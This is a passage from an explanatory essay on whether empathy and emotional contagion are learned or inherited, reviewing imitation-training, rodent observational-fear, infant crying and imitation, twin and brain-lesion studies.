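| 200 ms | 47 ms | 23 ms |
| 300 ms | 39 ms | 21 ms |
| 400 ms | 34 ms | 17 ms |

Training reduced imitation but did not eliminate it when the cue came at least 100 milliseconds after the movement. It did not reduce imitation when the two appeared together. Genovese and colleagues suggest that people have a fast, rigid route from seeing a movement to copying it and a slower, flexible one, and that training affects only the slower route. Alternatively, people may have learned to suppress the urge to copy, and this suppression takes a moment to work.

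Earlier experiments with magnetic pulses had also disagreed about timing. According to Genovese and colleagues, Barchiesi and Cattaneo (2013) found that training changed only the later muscle responses. In *Timecourse of mirror and counter-mirror effects measured with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, Cavallo, Heyes and colleagues (2014) found a change at every delay that had shown a mirror response before training, and concluded that one associative route was probably enough to explain the results. But their training experiment tested no delay shorter than 200 milliseconds, so it could have missed a faster route.

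Under the simple rule, a link weakens at the same rate whether it took sixteen pairings or a lifetime to build, so several hundred contrary trials should have reduced imitation at every delay. A supporter of association can give up that simplification, since animals often recover a response they seemed to have lost. Genovese and colleagues accept that lifelong associations might resist a short course of training, and that experience may have built the fast route. But if training only adds a new response on top of an old one, then Catmur's reversal is little evidence about the origin of the old one. The finger experiments show that association can produce a mirror response or its opposite in adults, but not that infants acquire their first mirror responses this way.

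### Training people to feel the wrong emotion

Findings about finger movements also may not apply to emotions. In 2018 Heyes acknowledged that nobody had tested whether the anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate acquire their mirror properties through association. Her evidence for learning came from the motor areas, while her evidence about emotion was mainly behavioural.

The most important behavioural evidence is an experiment that Englis and colleagues published in 1982. As Heyes describes it, some participants saw another person in distress while having an unpleasant experience themselves, and others while having a pleasant one. The team measured participants' facial expressions and bodily arousal and asked them how they felt. Matching pairings strengthened the empathic response and mismatched pairings weakened it. After only sixteen mismatched trials, participants' facial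 expressions and arousal showed either indifference to the other person or responses that Englis and colleagues called "envious" and "sadistic".

This is close to what the simple rule predicts for Nora and her brother, and a learning rate of 0.2 would be fast enough to account for it. But the experiment has another possible explanation. Adults who notice that they do well when a stranger does badly may come to see the stranger as a rival. Their faces would then reflect what they think of the situation, and their basic tendency to catch distress might be intact.

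*Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* reports a larger, similar test, with four online experiments and 1,500 American adults. According to Neuroscience News' *Empathy Can Be Emotionally Conditioned*, participants watched a cartoon character enjoy playing with a dog or fall off a bicycle, and after each scene they saw a number showing what they had won or lost. Those who tended to win when the character was happy later reported more empathy for it in new scenes, where they had nothing to gain. In the last experiment, they were also more likely to choose a gift card that the character would like, even when it meant losing points.

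The effect carried over to new scenes, so people seem to have attached value to the character's happiness and not just to a particular picture of a smile. This is more than a link between a facial expression and a bodily response. But the participants rated their own feelings, and giving up points for a character is closer to concern than to contagion. The experiments are therefore better evidence that association can make people care than that it makes them catch a feeling.

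A later brain-scanning study, *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning* (2024), comes closer to addressing the gap that Heyes identified. Participants observed people who showed either a lot of empathy or very little for someone in pain. The participants' own empathy ratings shifted, and so did the processing of other people's pain in their anterior insula. The insula's response to others' pain can therefore change through learning. But these participants learned from other people's reactions, whereas Heyes's hypothesis is about pairing one's own pain with the signs of someone else's.

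### Rodents with and without experience of shocks

Researchers can control a rodent's experience far more easily than a person's. Heyes cites two experiments as evidence that rodents catch fear from an animal receiving shocks only if they have been shocked themselves. Russell Church published the first in 1959, and Atsak, Orre and colleagues published the second in 2011, in *Experience Modulates Vicarious Freezing in Rats*.

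Atsak and colleagues gave some female rats four brief foot shocks. Two days later, each rat watched a cage-mate receive five longer ones through a transparent, perforated divider. This took place in a chamber with different walls, lighting and smell, so that the chamber itself would not remind the rats of their own shocks. The previously shocked rats froze while they watched. Freezing did not increase significantly from beforehand in rats that had not been shocked, or in rats whose cage-mates stood on a plastic sheet that blocked the current. The previously shocked rats also spent more time close to the divider than the others.

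Atsak and colleagues explain this by association, as Carrillo and colleagues later did for their own rats. A rat in pain can learn to associate pain with its own squeaks, the odours it gives off, and the silence when it stops running and freezes. Distressed rats also make calls at about 22 kilohertz, too high for humans to hear. A rat that has linked its own calls to pain should fear them, but Atsak and colleagues found that recordings of these calls alone caused no more freezing than a control sound. In a small pilot study, the full recordings did make rats freeze, and the effect was stronger in rats that had experienced shocks. The important cue may be an audible squeak or a combination of sounds.

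Sanders, Mayford and Jeste (2013), in *Empathic Fear Responses in Mice*, tested whether shocks just make mice more nervous about everything. One group received six shocks, another had to swim for two minutes in water too deep to stand in, and a third stayed in the home cage. The next day each mouse watched another mouse receive six shocks. The previously shocked mice froze for more than 20% of the time on average, and up to 40% by the last shock, while the other two groups froze for between about 2% and 5%. When a layer of cling film protected the other mouse from the shocks, the previously shocked observers no longer froze, so they were not reacting to the equipment. General nervousness is therefore a poor explanation for the freezing, unless the swim was much less stressful than the shocks.

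Sanders and colleagues interpret the freezing as recognition of a shared experience. A simpler interpretation is that the observing mouse has learned to associate squeaking and jumping with shocks, and treats those behaviors as a warning. This would still count as emotional contagion, because contagion doesn't require the observer to understand what the other mouse is experiencing.

Other researchers have found that mice that have never been shocked still freeze when another mouse is shocked. The best-known report is by Jeon and colleagues (2010), described in *Social circuits and their dysfunction in autism spectrum disorder*. Inactivating the anterior cingulate or deleting a particular calcium channel there weakens the response. *Roles of mediodorsal thalamus in observational fear-related neural activity* (2025) reports that inhibiting the pathway from the cingulate to the amygdala during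 the other mouse's shocks also weakens it. These results contradict the claim that rodents must feel a shock before they can respond to another's.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how much shock the observer sees another animal receive. In Sanders's experiment, the other mouse received six one-second shocks of 0.7 milliamps. The protocol in *A modified mouse model for observational fear learning* uses two-second shocks of 1 milliamp every ten seconds for four minutes, for a total of 48 seconds of shock instead of six. Atsak and colleagues suspected that their inexperienced rats might also have frozen if the shocks had been stronger or more frequent. They also raised sex and species as possible explanations, though Sanders found no difference between male and female mice. Experience still seems to matter in mice. *Ventromedial prefrontal neurons represent self-states shaped by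 vicarious fear in male mice* describes an experiment in which each observer first received a shock, because earlier research had found that this makes observers respond more.

On this evidence, experience of shocks strengthens contagion considerably, but mice can show some contagion without it. This is compatible with Heyes's hypothesis, because a mouse that has never had a shock has still been hurt and frightened. Atsak and colleagues make the same point about their inexperienced rats, which had been flown in from the United States and grabbed by unfamiliar humans. These rats would have had chances to link their own squeaks with distress, if only weakly. The evidence is also compatible with Preston and de Waal's theory, which predicts that experience strengthens an inherited response.

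The reply about earlier distress can explain away almost any positive result, so a fair test would have to remove the relevant experience altogether, as Gottlieb did when he silenced duckling embryos. Researchers could, for example, raise mice that cannot hear themselves or their littermates squeak, restore their hearing, and see whether a squeak frightens them the first time they hear one. If it did, that would be strong evidence against learned matching, at least for squeaks.

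### Could genes steer the learning?

Heyes cites Del Giudice and colleagues (2009) and Ferrari and colleagues (2013), among others, for a position between an inherited match and one that comes entirely from unbiased learning. People may inherit a tendency to learn matching links more readily than mismatched ones. Learning does have biases of this sort. John Garcia and Robert Koelling showed in 1966 that rats readily learn to avoid a taste that came before sickness, but hardly learn to avoid a light and a noise that did.

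Under the rule, such a bias would mean different learning rates. Suppose α is 0.2 when the emotions match and 0.02 when they don't. After sixteen pairings, the matching link is at 0.97 and the mismatched one at 0.28. The mismatched link would also reach 0.97, but only after about 177 pairings. An experimenter who measured both after long training would see no difference, so a test for bias has to compare how quickly the two links form.

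Heyes argues against such a bias by pointing out that Englis's participants became indifferent or counter-empathic within sixteen trials, which is hard to reconcile with a strong bias. A weaker bias is harder to rule out because the participants were adults. The mismatched group had plenty of empathy to lose, while the matched group may already have been near the maximum, so comparing the two groups' changes is not a fair test of which response is learned faster. In 2018, Heyes listed as an open question whether animals learn empathic and counter-empathic responses at the same rate, and the experiment that would settle it had not yet been done.

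Heyes also cites evidence that physicians' brains respond less than other people's to the sight of pain, a difference that appears within about 110 milliseconds, and that empathy declines during medical training. She reasons that an inherited adaptation should be buffered against something as ordinary as frequent exposure to pain, whereas a learned link should change with it. But many unlearned responses also fade with repetition, such as jumping at a loud noise, so this evidence doesn't show that the link is learned.

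Besides biasing the learning rate, genes can canalize development, which means making an outcome much the same across a wide range of environments. They could do this by shaping what a child experiences. If babies are born inclined to look at faces and parents are born inclined to copy babies, nearly every child will receive the pairings it needs, even though no gene specifies which expression goes with which feeling. This possibility is compatible with Heyes's hypothesis, and her failure to find a learning bias is not evidence against it.

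The difference would show up in children whose surroundings provide few good pairings. Heyes warns that "we cannot take it for granted that empathy will spring up" in each new generation, regardless of upbringing. With an inherited bias, a few good pairings might make up for many bad ones. Without it, a child whom nobody mirrors could grow up barely responding to a frightened face. Even that child would have heard its own crying, though, so by Heyes's reasoning distress at the sound of crying should be much harder to lose than distress at the sight of a face.

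## Evidence from infants and twins

Newborns are the obvious people to test to find out whether children learn to share other people's feelings, because they have had so few chances to learn anything. But a three-day-old has already heard herself cry many times. According to Heyes's learned matching hypothesis, that is enough experience for her to link the sound of crying with distress. Responses to facial expressions should be a better test, because a newborn has never seen her own face.

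### Babies who cry when others cry

Psychologists have known since the 1920s that newborns tend to cry when they hear crying. Simner tested this with three-day-olds in 1971. The babies cried most when they heard a baby about their own age, and less when they heard white noise, an artificial cry or an older infant (Vreden, Renner and colleagues, 2025, *Contagious Crying Revisited*). Sagi and Hoffman (1976) and Martin and Clark (1982) also found that newborns cry when they hear other newborns cry. According to Heyes, the comparison sounds in these experiments included white noise as loud as the crying and the cries of an infant chimpanzee, so loudness can't explain the effect.

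Nativists, who believe in an inherited matching mechanism, conclude that babies are born with a tendency to become distressed when others are. In their view, white noise has little effect because it doesn't signal distress. Heyes explains the same results by learning, since another newborn sounds much like the baby herself, while white noise and chimpanzees don't. At the learning rate of 0.2 used earlier, sixteen bouts of crying would be enough to build a strong link between the sound of crying and distress, and many babies will have cried that many times by the third day.

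Heyes thinks two details favour learning. One is that newborns respond less to the cries of older infants. Those cries sound less like a newborn's own, so a learned response to them should be weaker, whereas it is hard to see why inherited empathy would be weaker for older babies. This point is fair but not decisive, because Preston and de Waal's theory makes no clear prediction about whose cries should upset a newborn most. They trace contagion to parental care and the detection of danger, but a three-day-old can neither look after anyone nor run away.

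Experiments conflict on how newborns respond to recordings of their own cries. Simner found some evidence that they cry more at their own cries than at another baby's. Heyes would expect this, because on her account babies learn the response by hearing themselves cry. Martin and Clark found the opposite. Heyes, drawing on work by Dondi and colleagues (1999) and others, attributes their result to novelty. The babies had produced their "own" cries only 30 seconds before the test, but had never heard the other baby's.

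That may well be right, but then learned matching is consistent with either result, so neither is strong evidence for it. A better experiment would make the two recordings equally familiar before comparing them. Still, if babies respond differently to their own cries, they must have retained something about how those cries sound, which makes it more plausible that they could learn to link the sound to distress so early.

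Children who are born deaf and later receive a hearing device might provide a more direct test. They have felt distress and cried without hearing themselves. If crying upset them the first time they heard it, and other equally loud and unfamiliar sounds did not, that would be strong evidence against Heyes's account of contagious crying.

### Sharing distress or disliking a noise

Ruffman, Lorimer and Scarf objected in 2017 that crying might upset babies simply because it is a horrible sound, as fingernails on a blackboard are for adults. White noise and silence are poor controls for this because neither is as unpleasant as crying. Many of the early experiments also played crying for four to six minutes, and babies often became upset only after two or three, so they may just have been reacting to how long the sound had lasted.

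Ruffman and colleagues followed this up in 2019 by showing two-year-olds one-minute videos of a baby crying, laughing or babbling, or of a baby with a neutral face accompanied by white noise matched to the acoustics of crying. The toddlers looked happier when the baby laughed, but they reacted to crying and to the matched noise with similar, slightly negative expressions.

Vreden and colleagues tested the objection on a larger scale. They recruited 313 infants aged 10 to 11 months: 203 from the Ugandan city of Mbarara, 53 from the rural area of Budongo and 57 from north-east England. Each baby sat on their mother's lap, watched a video of bubbles and heard a minute of crying. In a separate trial they heard a minute of laughing, babbling or an artificial siren edited to rise and fall in loudness as crying does. The team covered the mothers' ears so that their reactions would not influence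 the babies. They rated the babies' faces and voices from 0 to 3 for signs of emotion, and used a thermal camera to track the temperature of the nose, which changes when emotional arousal alters blood flow.

Crying produced more negative expressions than the siren, by an average of 0.16 points on the scale from 0 to 3 (p = 0.034). Nose temperature also changed about a quarter of a degree more for crying than for the siren, and about an eighth of a degree more than for babbling. So babies near the end of their first year seem to react to something about crying beyond its unpleasantness. But the siren is an imperfect control, because it copied the rhythm of crying but not every acoustic feature that might make crying unpleasant.

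The temperature results are weaker evidence of contagion than they appear. Laughter changed the temperature of babies' noses as much as crying did, and noses could warm or cool after either sound. The changes therefore show that a baby was aroused but not that it was distressed, and contagion requires the baby to feel an emotion similar to the one it hears. The babies whose temperature changed most also did not show the strongest expressions. The case for a shared feeling depends mainly on the small difference in the babies' faces and voices, and babies showed visible emotion in only about half of the trials with crying or laughter.

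Vreden and colleagues expected the Ugandan babies to be less expressive, because their mothers tend to prefer calm infants, but found no difference between the sites, except that British babies showed larger temperature changes in response to every sound. Heyes predicts that contagion will vary between cultures with how often adults mirror children's emotions. But babies everywhere hear themselves cry, so she has little reason to expect a difference for this sound, and finding none does not favour an inherited link. At 10 months, the babies were also old enough to have learned the link. The study is better evidence against the idea that crying is just an unpleasant noise than for either explanation of contagion.

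In *Do babies perceive cries as speech?*, Lucarini, de la Cruz-Pavía and colleagues (2026) played newborn cries and French sentences to 25 babies one to four days old in a Paris hospital. To track brain activity, they shone near-infrared light through the scalp and measured blood oxygen near the brain's surface. Cries produced a stronger response than speech in the right temporal lobe, which processes sound. Italian adults who knew no French showed the reverse.

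The babies had heard French for months before birth, so familiarity would favour speech. Lucarini and colleagues suggest that cries have a stronger effect because babies can produce them. Compared with silence, cries also activated an area on the left that extends into the frontal lobe, near the regions that control movement, but speech did not. The researchers take this as a sign that hearing and producing sounds are linked from birth.

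A link of this kind would be a step towards a matching mechanism for crying, but the evidence for it is weak. In the direct comparison, responses to cries and speech differed reliably only in and around the right temporal lobe, not in the frontal lobe. Two responses in an area may be much the same even if only one passes the threshold for significance. Lucarini and colleagues also acknowledge that general arousal might have strengthened the response to cries. They tested 70 babies but excluded 45, 22 of them for fussing or crying, and they attribute the high number to contagious crying. The results therefore probably leave out the babies most prone to it.

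Even if the frontal response is real, it may be learned. Lucarini and colleagues attribute it to the babies' experience of producing cries, which Heyes thinks builds the link.

### Do newborns copy faces?

In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies a few weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues, opened their mouths or moved their hands. Five years later Field and colleagues reported that newborns copied facial expressions in their first few days. If newborns can do this, they can match a face they see to their own, which they have never seen, and the simplest explanation is that they inherited this ability. Many theorists then treated newborn imitation as the beginning of social understanding, and some attributed it to inborn mirror neurons.

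Other laboratories often failed to repeat the result. In the largest test, Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) saw 106 babies at one, three, six and nine weeks of age, though not every baby completed every session. An experimenter showed them eleven displays for up to a minute each. Nine were human actions, including sticking out the tongue, a happy face and a sad face. The other two were moving objects, a cylinder that slid out of a tube like a tongue and a box that opened like a mouth. Oostenbroek's team counted a gesture as imitation only if babies made it more often after seeing it than after each of the ten other displays, and no gesture met that standard. The British Psychological Society called this comparison more robust than the usual one with one or two alternatives.

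Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018), in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, listed eleven flaws in this experiment. Among other things, they objected that:

- each session was long and tiring, yet the adult demonstrated each action for at most 30 seconds;
- some of the babies were drowsy;
- newborns are physically unable to make two of the sounds, a tongue click and the vowel "ee";
- the team did not count a happy or sad face if the baby also made a sound.

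They then reanalysed the data, comparing how often babies stuck out their tongues after seeing someone do so with the average for the ten other displays. On this measure, the babies imitated at all four ages, with effect sizes (d) between 0.24 and 0.40. A d of 0.40 means the average difference was 40% of the standard deviation, which measures how much babies vary. In 39 of the 40 individual comparisons, babies stuck out their tongues more often after seeing someone do so than after the other display.

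The two analyses test different things. Suppose babies stick out their tongues whenever something excites them, and the tongue display is one of two or three especially exciting ones. It could then beat the average without any copying. Oostenbroek's requirement guards against this, but it is so strict that a real effect could easily fail it by chance. At nine weeks, for example, the tongue display beat nine of the ten others significantly and the tenth by a smaller margin. It seems likely that seeing a tongue does make young babies stick theirs out a little more. But the reanalysis covers only this gesture, which some researchers think works differently from the rest. It provides no evidence that babies copied the happy or sad face, the displays that matter most for empathy.

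Oostenbroek's team complained that the critics had thought of their objections only after seeing the result. Meltzoff's group replied in *Eliciting imitation in early infancy* (2019) that their objections came from recommendations already published. In *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, Nagy and colleagues (2019) added that most of the negative studies had tested babies after the first week of life, whereas most studies of younger babies had found imitation.

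*Does neonatal imitation exist?* (Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, 2021) combined 336 effect sizes from 26 papers to test whether newborns imitate. The average was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.96), between the conventional marks for a medium and a large effect, but the results varied far more than chance would explain. None of the thirteen differences in method that earlier reviewers had considered important, such as how long the adult performed the action and how the baby was supported, accounted for the variation, but the researchers' institution did. Six of the sixteen research groups consistently found imitation, and the others did not.

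Small, imprecise studies also tended to report the largest effects, which is what publication bias would produce. In an experiment that compares each baby with herself, an effect has to reach about d = 0.64 to be statistically significant with 12 babies, but only about 0.19 with 106. If researchers publish only significant results, small published studies will report large effects even if newborns don't imitate at all. Davis and colleagues give a possible example of selective reporting. In a 1992 paper, Meltzoff and Moore described pilot work with 48 babies, who often responded to a second adult by repeating what the first had done. That isn't straightforward imitation, and the paper gave no figures that a later analysis could include.

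Davis and colleagues leave two explanations open. Some laboratories may have a skill or procedure that nobody has identified, or the positive results may come from flexible methods and selective publication. Neither side is neutral, since all seven researchers who wrote the meta-analysis had worked on the 2016 experiment, and Meltzoff's co-authors included several of the researchers who had reported imitation. Davis and colleagues therefore recommend a joint experiment, with a protocol agreed in advance and a neutral arbiter.

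The evidence that newborns imitate is still too uncertain to support the idea of an inherited matching mechanism. But such a mechanism could exist even if newborns do not imitate. It could mature after the first weeks, and a baby might share a feeling without copying the facial expression that goes with it.

### Do babies prefer helpers?

Other experiments with infants are more relevant to concern than to contagion. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a puppet that tried and failed to climb a hill. A second puppet pushed it up and a third pushed it down. Given a choice between the helper and the hinderer, six- and ten-month-olds tended to reach for the helper. If babies want the climber to succeed, that desire might be an early form of empathic concern.

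*An Eye on Animacy and Intention* describes a simpler possible explanation for the babies' choices from Scarf and colleagues (2012), who argued that babies are attracted to whichever character they associate with the climber's bouncing. Later attempts to repeat the original result have had mixed success.

*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports by far the largest test of whether infants prefer helpers to hinderers. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and included 567 in the analysis. In the social version, 49.34% chose the helper. In a control version, where the characters pushed an object instead of helping or hindering a climber, 55.85% chose the character that pushed the object up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%, and the two figures did not differ reliably from each other.

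This result is strong evidence against a large preference in this experiment. If about half of the 567 infants saw the social version, the margin of error is roughly six percentage points either way. The result is therefore compatible with a true preference of 53%, but hard to reconcile with one of 60% or more.

The laboratories also showed a video instead of a live puppet show. PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates?* notes that a video gives every baby the same performance but may change how much they engage with the characters. Hamlin had already switched from puppets to video in a 2015 replication, and according to ManyBabies, the consortium behind the project, the laboratories set out to repeat that version. The negative result therefore counts more directly against the video version than against the puppet show.

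Hamlin has since reported evidence from much younger babies. In 2025 she, Alessandra Geraci and other colleagues showed pairs of short looping animations to five-day-olds, 90 in total according to Pediatric Oncall's *Newborns Prefer Kindness Over Hostility* (2025). In one experiment, one character approached another on one side of the screen and avoided it on the other. In two more, it helped the other character on one side and hindered it on the other. The babies looked longer at approaching and helping, but not when the team altered the animations so that the characters no longer interacted. In the University of British Columbia's *Kindness counts*, Hamlin argues that learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because five-day-olds sleep most of the time and see poorly at a distance, so they have probably never watched one person help another.

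Her argument against learning is much stronger here than for crying, because babies cannot produce this experience for themselves. It is less clear what the newborns preferred. Looking longer means that a scene holds a baby's attention, not that the baby approves of the helper or wants the climber to reach the top. Newborns may be drawn to one kind of movement between two objects. If so, evolution may have equipped them to notice social events, but they would still need a further reason to care how those events turn out. Other laboratories also need to repeat the experiment, particularly since a similar effect in older infants disappeared in a much larger sample.

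### Early signs of concern

The traditional view of development is that contagion comes first and concern grows out of it. Young babies catch distress but can't manage it or understand that it belongs to someone else, so they become upset. They turn their attention to the person who is suffering only later.

Maayan Davidov, Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues have challenged this timetable by looking for concern in the first year. Vreden and colleagues summarise this work as showing that infants near the end of that year respond to another's distress sometimes with concern and sometimes with distress of their own, but rarely do anything to help yet. In an experiment Roth-Hanania, Davidov and Zahn-Waxler published in 2011, each episode of another's distress lasted about a minute, and the infants very rarely became upset themselves.

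If babies can show concern while staying calm, concern may not need contagion as a first stage. The two could have separate origins. For example, contagion could be learned by association while concern comes from an innate drive. But a calm face doesn't rule out a mild shared feeling, and observers have to judge concern from small changes in expression. Vreden and colleagues warn that at low intensity it is hard to tell a baby who is worried about someone from one who is slightly upset. They also cite Abramson and colleagues (2019), who found that infants who reacted strongly to negative events were more empathic later if they could regulate their emotions. A tendency to become upset may therefore contribute to concern in a child who can calm down.

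Helping becomes easier to observe in the second year. *Altruistic helping in hungry human infants* reports that some 19-month-olds gave fruit to a stranger even when they were hungry, and a few gave away all of it. Infants with siblings helped more, as did infants from Asian or Hispanic/Latino backgrounds. The researchers attribute this to different opportunities for social contact and different ideas about how people depend on one another, but other differences between the families could be responsible.

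Giving away food while hungry is hard to explain as an attempt at immediate gain. However, a 19-month-old has already spent many months sharing games, praise and meals with other people. The behaviour would look the same whether it came from an innate drive, learned value that generalizes from the child's own hunger, or a habit that adults have rewarded.

### What twin studies measure

Identical twins have virtually the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic differences that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together. If identical twins are more alike in empathy than fraternal twins, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes. The simplest estimates are

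heritability = 2 × (r₁ − r₂), and effect of shared surroundings = 2r₂ − r₁,

where r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins. Suppose identical twins' scores correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins' at 0.3. Heritability is then 0.4 and the effect of shared surroundings is 0.1. The remaining 0.5 comes from experiences that the twins don't share and from errors of measurement.

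Genome-wide studies estimate a related quantity without twins. They use data on many common DNA variants in thousands of people to estimate how much of the variation in a trait is associated with those variants. The estimate is usually lower than a twin study's, partly because rare variants contribute to the twins' similarity but are mostly missing from the genome-wide data.

Researchers can estimate heritability separately for affective empathy, which is roughly sharing or responding to another's feelings, and cognitive empathy, which is recognising them. The two may not be equally heritable, and neither corresponds exactly to contagion. A questionnaire about affective empathy may ask how sorry people feel for others, which is concern. A test of cognitive empathy may ask them to name the emotion in a photograph, which they can do without feeling anything. One of the studies Heyes cites for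 a genetic contribution, Flom and Saudino (2017), is about callous and unemotional behaviour in young children. Explaining this lack of care for others is very different from explaining why a baby cries when another baby does.

Even if contagion could be measured perfectly, twin studies would still be hard to interpret, because genes can make a learned response heritable. Suppose two children learn to link frightened faces with fear at the same rate, α = 0.2, and neither inherits any part of the link. One is naturally more interested in faces and gets fifteen good pairings by a certain age, while the other gets five. By the rule for how associations grow, their links reach strengths of about 0.96 and 0.67. An identical twin of either child would probably be just as interested in faces and form a similar link, while a fraternal twin might not. A twin study would correctly show that contagion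 is heritable, even though every child in it had learned the link from scratch.

Other people's behaviour can amplify such an effect. A baby who smiles readily probably gets more smiles back, and so more of the mirroring that Heyes thinks is important. If her identical twin also smiles readily, both get extra practice, and the result counts as genetic in the calculation. Heyes points out that evidence linking empathy to genes for oxytocin and vasopressin, two hormones that affect social behaviour, could have a similar explanation.

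A genetic study would support an inherited matching mechanism only if it showed that genes favour matching responses over mismatched ones. It could measure how much faster twins learn to link another person's distress with their own distress than with their own pleasure. If identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins in this advantage, and differences in attention or general learning ability couldn't explain it, that would be evidence that genes influence the matching itself.

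## Evidence from brain damage and psychopathy

Brain damage can show whether a person needs a particular region to catch feelings, understand other people or care about them. Twin studies cannot show this. Neither can scans of healthy people, because a region may be active during a task without being necessary for it. Lesion studies compare people with damage in different parts of the brain. They are the human counterpart of the experiment that silenced part of the rat cingulate cortex, except that accidents and disease determine where the damage occurs. Most of them test adults, who have had decades to learn.

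### Sharing feelings and understanding them

Suppose Nora, now grown up, has a stroke. She no longer catches other people's distress, but she works out what they are thinking as well as ever. Her case alone could mean only that catching distress is the more fragile ability. If Sam has a stroke in a different part of the brain and shows the opposite pattern, fragility can't explain both cases, because each ability would have to be more fragile than the other. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of results a double dissociation and take it as evidence that the two abilities depend at least partly on different processes.

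*Two systems for empathy* (Shamay-Tsoory, Aharon-Peretz and Perry, 2009) reported a double dissociation between emotional and cognitive empathy. The study tested 11 patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Another 8 patients had damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, on the side of the frontal lobe, which includes the probable human counterpart of area F5 in monkeys. The comparison groups were 11 patients with damage behind the frontal lobes and 34 healthy people.

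Everyone filled in a questionnaire with four scales. The scales on taking other people's perspectives and imagining oneself into stories gave a score for cognitive empathy. Those on concern for others and one's own distress in tense situations gave a score for emotional empathy. Participants also picked the word that matched the emotion in each of 52 photographs of eyes. They then answered questions about eight stories in which one character secretly watches another move an object. To answer, they had to work out what the one who moved it thinks the watcher believes.

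The ventromedial patients did worse on the cognitive scales and the story task, and the inferior frontal patients did worse on the emotional scales and the eyes task. When the team combined the scores into a cognitive and an emotional index, the two groups had clearly different patterns (p = 0.001). Shamay-Tsoory and her co-authors concluded that the mirror neuron system is essential for emotional empathy.

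That conclusion goes too far. Choosing a word for the look in someone's eyes is closer to mentalizing than to contagion. The groups did not differ reliably on the concern scale, and the inferior frontal patients had the highest average (6.32, against 6.00 for healthy people). The reported emotional deficit on the questionnaire comes from the personal distress scale. Even there, the printed averages are slightly higher for these patients than for healthy people, which doesn't fit the deficit described in the text and may be a misprint. Only four of the eight had a markedly low emotional index. Most of the patients had closed head injuries, which can do damage that scans miss. Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues also acknowledge that a double dissociation shows that each process can be impaired without the other, and that the two may still overlap.

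Brain scans of people watching others in pain also suggest that the anterior insula is involved in empathy. Mount Sinai's *Researchers Identify Area Of The Brain That Processes Empathy* describes a 2012 study by Xiaosi Gu and colleagues, who showed photographs of people in pain to patients at a Beijing hospital. Three patients had damage in the anterior insula from tumour surgery. They had more trouble judging how the people in the photographs felt, and feeling empathy for them, than 14 healthy people or patients with damage to the anterior cingulate. The press release calls the insula "the only activity center of empathy", but three patients are too few to establish that.

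Stroke studies provide some further evidence that the insula contributes to empathy. *Social cognitive function in stroke survivors* summarises a study of 27 patients with right-hemisphere damage, in which loss of affective empathy was associated with damage to the anterior insula and the temporal pole, the front tip of the temporal lobe. Every patient with this loss also had trouble recognising emotion in tone of voice, though some patients with that trouble had kept their empathy. Some patients may therefore have failed to share other people's feelings partly because they did not recognise them.

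Losing empathy after insula damage also does not show that people understand others' pain by reproducing it there. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a person who still felt the emotional side of pain despite extensive damage to the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides of the brain. If a person can suffer without most of these regions, activity in them is a poor measure of suffering.

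Frontotemporal dementia, in which the frontal and temporal lobes waste away, often damages empathy too. According to *Cognitive and Affective Perspective-Taking*, the form that mainly changes behaviour unequally impairs patients' ability to work out what other people think and their ability to work out what other people feel. This suggests that the two abilities are partly separate, but there are only a handful of such studies. The disease also spreads through large areas of the brain and weakens planning and attention, so a patient may fail an empathy test because it is complicated.

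### Caring without an amygdala

Urbach–Wiethe disease is a rare inherited condition that can calcify the amygdala on both sides of the brain. People with damage to both amygdalae often struggle to recognise fear in faces, and *Neuroscience, Empathy, and Violent Crime in an Incarcerated Population* reports that such damage can impair affective empathy. One might therefore expect these people to be callous.

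Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) recount in *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* that SM, the best-known patient with such damage, gave a freezing stranger her only winter coat while she was living in poverty, and walked several miles through a severe thunderstorm to comfort a friend. One case cannot establish how amygdala damage usually affects people, and SM may be generous partly because she is unusually willing to approach strangers. But her case does show that a person can have strong empathic concern without a working amygdala. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues also mention a recent finding that people with damage to the basolateral part of the amygdala discriminate less between friends and strangers when deciding whom to benefit. The amygdala may therefore do more to direct concern than to produce it.

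Scheffer's team tested whether amygdala damage makes people avoid empathy. They asked 21 patients with amygdala damage to choose between two decks of cards 40 times. Each card showed a photograph of a child. One deck required them to write about what the child was feeling, and the other about what the child looked like. The amygdala patients chose the feelings deck 43% of the time, compared with 39% for 22 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 52% for 24 healthy people, but these differences were not statistically significant. The amygdala patients also found the feelings deck less unpleasant than the other groups did.

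This is weaker evidence than the case of SM in one respect, because all 21 patients had damage on only one side and the other amygdala may have compensated. A moderate deficit could also go undetected in groups of this size. Nobody benefits when a participant writes about a photograph, so the task measures willingness to think about feelings, which differs from willingness to help.

### Working for somebody else

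An explosion drove an iron rod through Phineas Gage's head and damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex. He could still speak, move and reason, but people who knew him said he no longer cared about others' feelings or his obligations to them. Modern patients with damage to this region often behave similarly. In an experiment described in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026), participants overheard someone talk about a personal tragedy and then divided money with that person. Most people gave more to a partner they believed was suffering, but patients with ventromedial damage did not.

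Sharing money is an awkward measure of concern because the giver loses whatever they give, so a patient who gives less may be greedier rather than less caring. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by measuring how much physical effort people would make to earn money for someone else. They tested 25 patients with ventromedial damage, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. On each trial, a participant could rest for one credit or squeeze a handle at 30 to 70% of their full strength for between two and ten credits, which the team converted into money. The money went to the participant on half the trials and to an anonymous stranger on the other half.

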